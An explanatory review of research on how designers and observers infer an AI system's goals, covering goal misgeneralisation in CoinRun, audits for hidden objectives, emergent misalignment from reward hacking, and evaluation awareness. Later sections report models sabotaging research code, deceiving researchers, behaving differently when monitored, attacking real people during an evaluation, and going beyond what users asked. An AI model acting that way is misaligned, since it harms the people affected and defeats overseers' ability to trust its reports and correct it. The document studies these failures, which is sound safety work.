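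The test can otherwise give wrong answers about the robot. If ten cans are certain either way, going and staying are equally good. A robot that still went would be acting optimally, but the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had never intended to get the cans. A robot that went to the kitchen whatever the experimenter changed would seem to intend nothing, and one that reacted to changes for no good reason would seem to intend things it did not. The definitions may also agree for less capable agents, but the proof does not guarantee it.

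Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make the user say "banana", and when the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It no longer hinted if the user had already suggested a banana, but still did if the user had suggested an apple. This is consistent with GPT-4 intending to make the user say "banana" and not just name any fruit.

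Another result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have already known, and the extra sentence led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. The experimenters added the sentence to fix the outcome, but it also gave GPT-4 new information, which could explain the refusal.

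### What adapting well reveals about beliefs

A system that adapts well to many different changes must have learned a lot about how its surroundings work. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a precise version of this claim in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent learns what change someone has made to its surroundings and has to choose well without further training. If it makes the best choice after every change in a large class, then in almost all such problems its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its success.

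The proof relies on the points at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose a program predicts each morning whether there are cans in the kitchen and scores 1 if right. There are cans on 80% of mornings, but the observer doesn't know this. An experimenter announces that they will remove any cans with probability m, which makes the probability of finding cans 0.8(1 − m). The best prediction changes from yes to no when this probability falls below 0.5, at m = 0.375. An observer who sees the program switch there can calculate, without looking in the kitchen, that the original probability of cans was 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

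The observer's estimate is less precise when the program is imperfect. If the program's expected score can be up to 0.05 below the best, it may switch anywhere between m = 0.34 and m = 0.41, and the estimate will fall between 76% and 84%. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, when the agent's shortfall is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy after any such change.

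The agent's choices therefore contain the same information as a causal model, but this doesn't show that the agent stores the information in any particular form. The theorems cover only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't change the conditions that determine its success, as when a doctor assesses a patient's risk. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to extend the theorems to other tasks.

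For a designer, the most important limit is that the observer must already know the agent's utility function. Suppose the program valued a correct "no" 1.5 times as much as a correct "yes". It would switch at m = 0.25, and an observer who assumed equal values would infer that there are cans on 67% of mornings. Knowing the reward a system was trained on therefore helps an observer recover its beliefs only if the system pursues that reward.

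### Degrees of goal-directedness

The causal method divides systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. Given a utility function U, they take every level of success that is possible and find the most random policy that achieves it. This produces a family of policies that covers both skilled and clumsy pursuit of U and assumes as little else as possible. The maximum-entropy goal-directedness of a policy π is then

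MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | O_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

where π′ ranges over the family, D over the system's decisions, O_D is what the system observes before a decision and n_D is the number of options it has. The formula compares the best-fitting member of the family with a random guess as predictors of the system's choices.

If a mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability that policy gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess averages ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest score possible for one choice between two options. A mouse that always went away from it would also score 0.69, since behaviour that consistent is unlikely to be an accident.

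MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where a program had to reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. They widened the region step by step and took an optimal policy for each width. They scored each policy against the true reward and against the best-fitting utility function they could find by training a neural network.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting utility found |
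|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching a wider region is weaker evidence of pursuit because it is easier to do by accident, although the score rises slightly at the last step. The right-hand column stays high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts that behaviour better than the true reward does. Even a perfect policy can therefore appear to have a narrower goal than the one its designer wrote.

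The measure cannot show whether the can-collecting robot's goal is to get cans or to be in the kitchen. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect one thing only through another, the system will seem at least as goal-directed towards the second as towards the first. If the robot's location alone determines how many cans it gets, location will score at least as high as cans. Any policy without randomness also scores the maximum for the goal of performing the actions it performs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be pointless. The score also describes behaviour only in the conditions tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating it after interventions might help, which would bring the measure closer to the causal method.

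### Whether language models do their best

A weak system may fail at a goal because it lacks the ability or because it does not try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's results with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

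If a model's towers would average 15 centimetres with random choices and 18 with full use of its abilities, but actually average 17, the model scores 2/3. A model can do a task badly and still score 1 if it does as well as it can.

The experimenters tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and a model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To find out how well a model could do this task, the experimenters first asked it only to estimate one block's height. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks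 into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia would interrupt the work. Each model made 30 attempts at each task for each number of blocks.

Most of the models performed worse than their abilities allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but no better than the others when it also had to work out which towers to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results,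 but it still did not use its full abilities.

The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something stable about each model. The results do not describe current systems, since all eight models are old and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. The researchers also measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained some of these models to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing one of those goals instead.

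## Checking whether the trained system pursues the specified goal

A designer who knows which goal the reward was meant to encourage can look for situations where a system with that goal would act differently from one with a different goal, and test the trained system in those situations.

### How a correct reward can produce another goal

Suppose the can-collecting robot picks up any can it touches, and during training the only can is always in the same corner of the kitchen. One designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each can it picks up. A second designer trains an identical robot and gives it a reward of 1 for each visit to that corner. Both robots get the same rewards at the same moments. The training program receives only the numbers, so if the two robots start with the same weights and make the same random choices, they get the same updates and end up with the same weights.

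The first designer therefore can't argue that the robot wants cans because the reward was for cans, since a reward for visiting a corner would have produced the same robot. If the robot has learned one goal rather than the other, the cause must be something the two training runs share, such as the network's structure or the learning method's tendency to pick up some patterns before others. An observer who infers rewards from behaviour faces a similar ambiguity, but here even having the training code doesn't resolve it.

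In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its reward described. If the system stops doing anything sensible, they call that a capability failure. Goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach general skills, and another goal that correlates with the reward during training but not later. Almost every realistic task meets both conditions. They expect systems to learn the other goal when it is simpler to recognise than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback.

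### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best-known used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. A computer generated the levels, so the program couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

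The experimenters then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The trained program still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

They also trained programs with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels, and a share of 2% was enough to make the programs much more likely to go for the coin. This is surprising because a program that ignored coins would lose so few points. If it still hit half of the randomly placed ones by accident, then at 10 points per coin it would lose an average of only 10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.1 points per level.

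Three further experiments had a similar design:

| Game | During training | During the test | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
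| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the last game, the program was rewarded only for opening chests. Each chest used up one key, and the test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The program had apparently come to pursue keys for their own sake, although it had never been rewarded for collecting them.

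The yellow line case is different because neither object in the test was a yellow line, and the reward function as written doesn't determine which of the two was closer to what the designer wanted. The program chose the gem 89% of the time, so it went by colour more than by shape. That choice was a mistake only if the designer had meant it to collect lines.

### What the program was after

"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" both fit the CoinRun results. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The program reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which favours "run to the right".

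The program had an actor and a critic. The critic's estimates of future reward were highest when the character stood just in front of the wall, and were much the same whether or not a coin was visible. An engineer who had inferred the program's goal from its value function would have concluded that the goal was to be at the wall, and would have expected the character to stop there or turn back. This is a problem for theories that locate a system's desires in its value function, at least for learners of this type.

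The experimenters also tested whether the method of *Agents and Devices* could recognise this kind of failure by applying it to paths through a small grid. A path that led reliably to the wrong square got a 99.99% probability of agency, the same as one that led to the right square, while a path that got stuck got 7%. So an observer could be confident that a system was an agent even when its designer had failed to give it the intended goal.

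*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later reproduced the original failure and found a partial remedy, which was to spread the coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of each training level. Programs trained this way went for coins anywhere in a level. But in the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues had found that programs kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. A designer can't tell in advance how much variety in training will be enough.

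The paper *CoinRun* (2023) shows that test results can be hard to interpret. Its standard program reached the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline program, which did so in 55.50%. The difference could mean only that the standard program was better at avoiding lava and monsters. In one level it jumped up and down endlessly at the right-hand end, with the coin to its left. A program trained by the paper's own method went back for the coin in that level, and reached it in 65.42% of levels overall.

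In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let the program ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This consistently improved its results, but when the decision to ask depended on the program's internal state, it asked only after it had gone wrong. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin. If that is right, this program could not have wanted the coin on Schroeder's theory, which requires an agent to represent what it desires, even though its reward depended only on the coin.

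### A wrong goal or a wrong reward

A wrongly written reward can lead to similar behaviour for a different reason. A robot that drains its battery and docks all day, because its reward gives points for docking, scores very well on that reward but doesn't do what the designer wanted. A robot that has learned to visit the kitchen corner, and keeps going there after the cans have moved, fails the designer and also scores badly on the reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the training reward, on which a misgeneralising system scores poorly.

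If designers keep calculating the reward after training, they can detect the corner-visiting robot by a fall in its score. The same check would give them false reassurance about the other robot.

The CoinRun designers arguably did make a mistake in their specification, since they chose training levels in which the coin never moved. But if specification includes choosing the training levels, it is a much bigger job than writing a reward function, because the designer has to foresee every difference that might matter later. A designer who thinks to vary the coin's position might still overlook its colour.

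### Checking candidate desires against a record

Designers often have several guesses about which goal a system has learned to pursue. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) turns such guesses into hypotheses that anyone with a record of the system's behaviour can check, without access to its reward function or internal states.

The observer first chooses a simple vocabulary for describing situations, such as "holding an onion" or "the pot is empty". From the record, a program calculates how often the system does each thing in each situation and what happens next. A candidate desire, d, then consists of a set of situations, S_d, and the action, a_d, that would fulfil the desire there. Two numbers give a first check:

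- P(s ∈ S_d) is how often the system is in a situation where it could fulfil the desire.
- P(a_d | s ∈ S_d) is how often it takes the fulfilling action when it is in one.

A system may spend very little time in such situations, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also measure how likely it is to reach one and then act:

I_d(s) = Σ_p P(a_d | last state of p) × P(p)

Here p ranges over the paths from state s to a situation where the system could fulfil the desire. Suppose the can-collecting robot goes from the lobby to the corridor 80% of the time, from the corridor to the kitchen 90% of the time, and picks up a can in the kitchen 95% of the time, and otherwise goes back to its charger for the day. Its intention to pick up a can is 0.95 in the kitchen, 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86 in the corridor and 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.68 in the lobby. The observer sets a threshold for believing in an intention. If the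 threshold is 0.7, the observer believes the robot intends to get a can once it is in the corridor, and if it is 0.6, the observer already believes this when the robot is in the lobby. A lower threshold explains more of the behaviour, but more of the explanations turn out wrong.

Researchers tested whether a set of candidate desires could explain the behaviour of programs that played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup. The candidates were to deliver soup, to start a new pot and to add an onion to a pot already in preparation. In a kitchen that kept the two cooks apart, one program often started pots and added onions but never delivered soup. This may not be a defect, because cooks in that kitchen do best by specialising and its partner could make the deliveries. Another program never reached a situation where it could fulfil any of the three desires, so its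 behaviour remained unexplained.

This method can refute a designer's guess about the system's goal, which makes it more useful than describing the system in terms of goals. But it tests only the guesses people have made, and only under the recorded conditions. For example, the hypothesis that the agent wanted to touch the coin would have passed easily in the CoinRun training levels.

### Finding a goal that someone else trained in

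Researchers can directly compare what a designer knows with what an observer can discover by having one group train a goal into a model and others try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. Its hidden objective was to do whatever reward models supposedly rate highly, even if users would not want it.

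Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had acquired it. The three that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data, provoking revealing answers and examining activity inside the network. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. A single failure is weak evidence that conversation is never enough, but the result fits the view that access matters. The successful teams also relied partly on the kind of evidence a designer has, since they searched the training data.

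The trainers knew which goal they had tried to instil, but the model might have learned only a list of separate habits. They therefore tested whether it would also exploit flaws that it had read about but never been rewarded for exploiting, and it did. Even though they had chosen the goal themselves, they needed an experiment to find out whether the model had learned it.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. They scored the pair on how accurate the reconstruction was. On a benchmark that required auditors to investigate a deliberately misaligned model end to end, AI agents with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without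 the model's training data. The scoring doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so they used independent methods to check their case studies.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons in a model before and after further training, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. The method requires the earlier version of the model, which a developer has but a customer usually lacks. In all these audits, somebody had deliberately planted the behaviour, so the auditors' findings could be checked against a known answer, which nobody has for a goal that arose by accident.

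### When cheating spreads

Accidental goals can arise when a model learns to cheat at its training tasks. To study this, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model information about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks that it could pass by cheating (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025).

After the model learned to cheat, it also did harmful things that no task had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so testing it only in conversation would have misled a developer.

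The cheating was a case of faulty reward, since it scored well, but the sabotage was not, since sabotage was no part of the reward for passing programming tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that when the instructions during training told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the harmful conduct largely did not appear. Training rewarded much the same behaviour with and without this instruction, yet it produced very different models. A designer who knew only the reward function and the scores could not have told which model would attempt sabotage.

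### Models that recognise a test

All these checks assume that a system's behaviour in a test is a guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Recent language models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

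The figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because it was suspicious. A lower figure from Anthropic is more relevant to whether suspicion affected behaviour. Investigators used interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of audit transcripts, they connected such signs to a specific choice the model made. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

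A model that aims to behave well and a model that aims to behave well only in tests will act the same way whenever they recognise a test, so more such tests would not distinguish them. The experimenter needs a test that the model mistakes for real use, and such tests get harder to construct as models improve. Another option is to examine the model's internal activity, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, believed it was in a test without mentioning it.

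A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

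This model is hard to interpret using the intentional stance. It was willing to harm people if it believed what it said when asked, or careless about whether they existed if it believed its reasoning during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of failed alignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because a model trying only to pass would also behave well.

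### Reading a model from the inside

Developers have often relied on the reasoning that models write down before they act. That reasoning has become less informative because models can now do more without writing anything. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best in AISI's tests was about six minutes.

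Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to explain fully the mechanisms inside a network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including tools that detect misbehaviour the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic already uses monitors that work by translating internal activity into text, but the team does not consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools can give investigators leads, but finding nothing wrong does not prove that a model has the specified goal.

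Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, engineers may eventually be able to read a model's goals from its weights. But even if they knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out how billions of neurons together produce a choice. And as the CoinRun critic illustrates, the part of a model that seems to encode its goal may not be the part that governs its behaviour.

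Developers combine evidence from design with evidence from observation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. The company concludes that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" based on how it trained the models, and "unlikely" based on tests of the finished models. It draws the slightly stronger conclusion from the tests, even though it designed the training and can inspect every step of it. It also acknowledges, as a limitation, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

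Outside reviewers were less convinced. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. Their review relied on Anthropic's own account, so they largely had to trust the developer's description of its system.

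### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in September after testing it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and to the model's willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had also failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

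OpenAI had chosen the model's training and published the Model Spec, but it probably wouldn't have planned a release if it had known from these what the model would be like. It seems to have found out by testing. The tests worked in this case, but one success doesn't show how many problems similar tests miss.

The two news reports describe what the model did but do not establish why. The model may have learned to deceive because deceptive answers earned high scores in training, or it may have acquired a goal that training never rewarded. OpenAI could investigate this by scoring the deceptive answers with the same method it used in training. High scores would suggest that the reward was the problem, and low scores would suggest that the model had learned to pursue something else.
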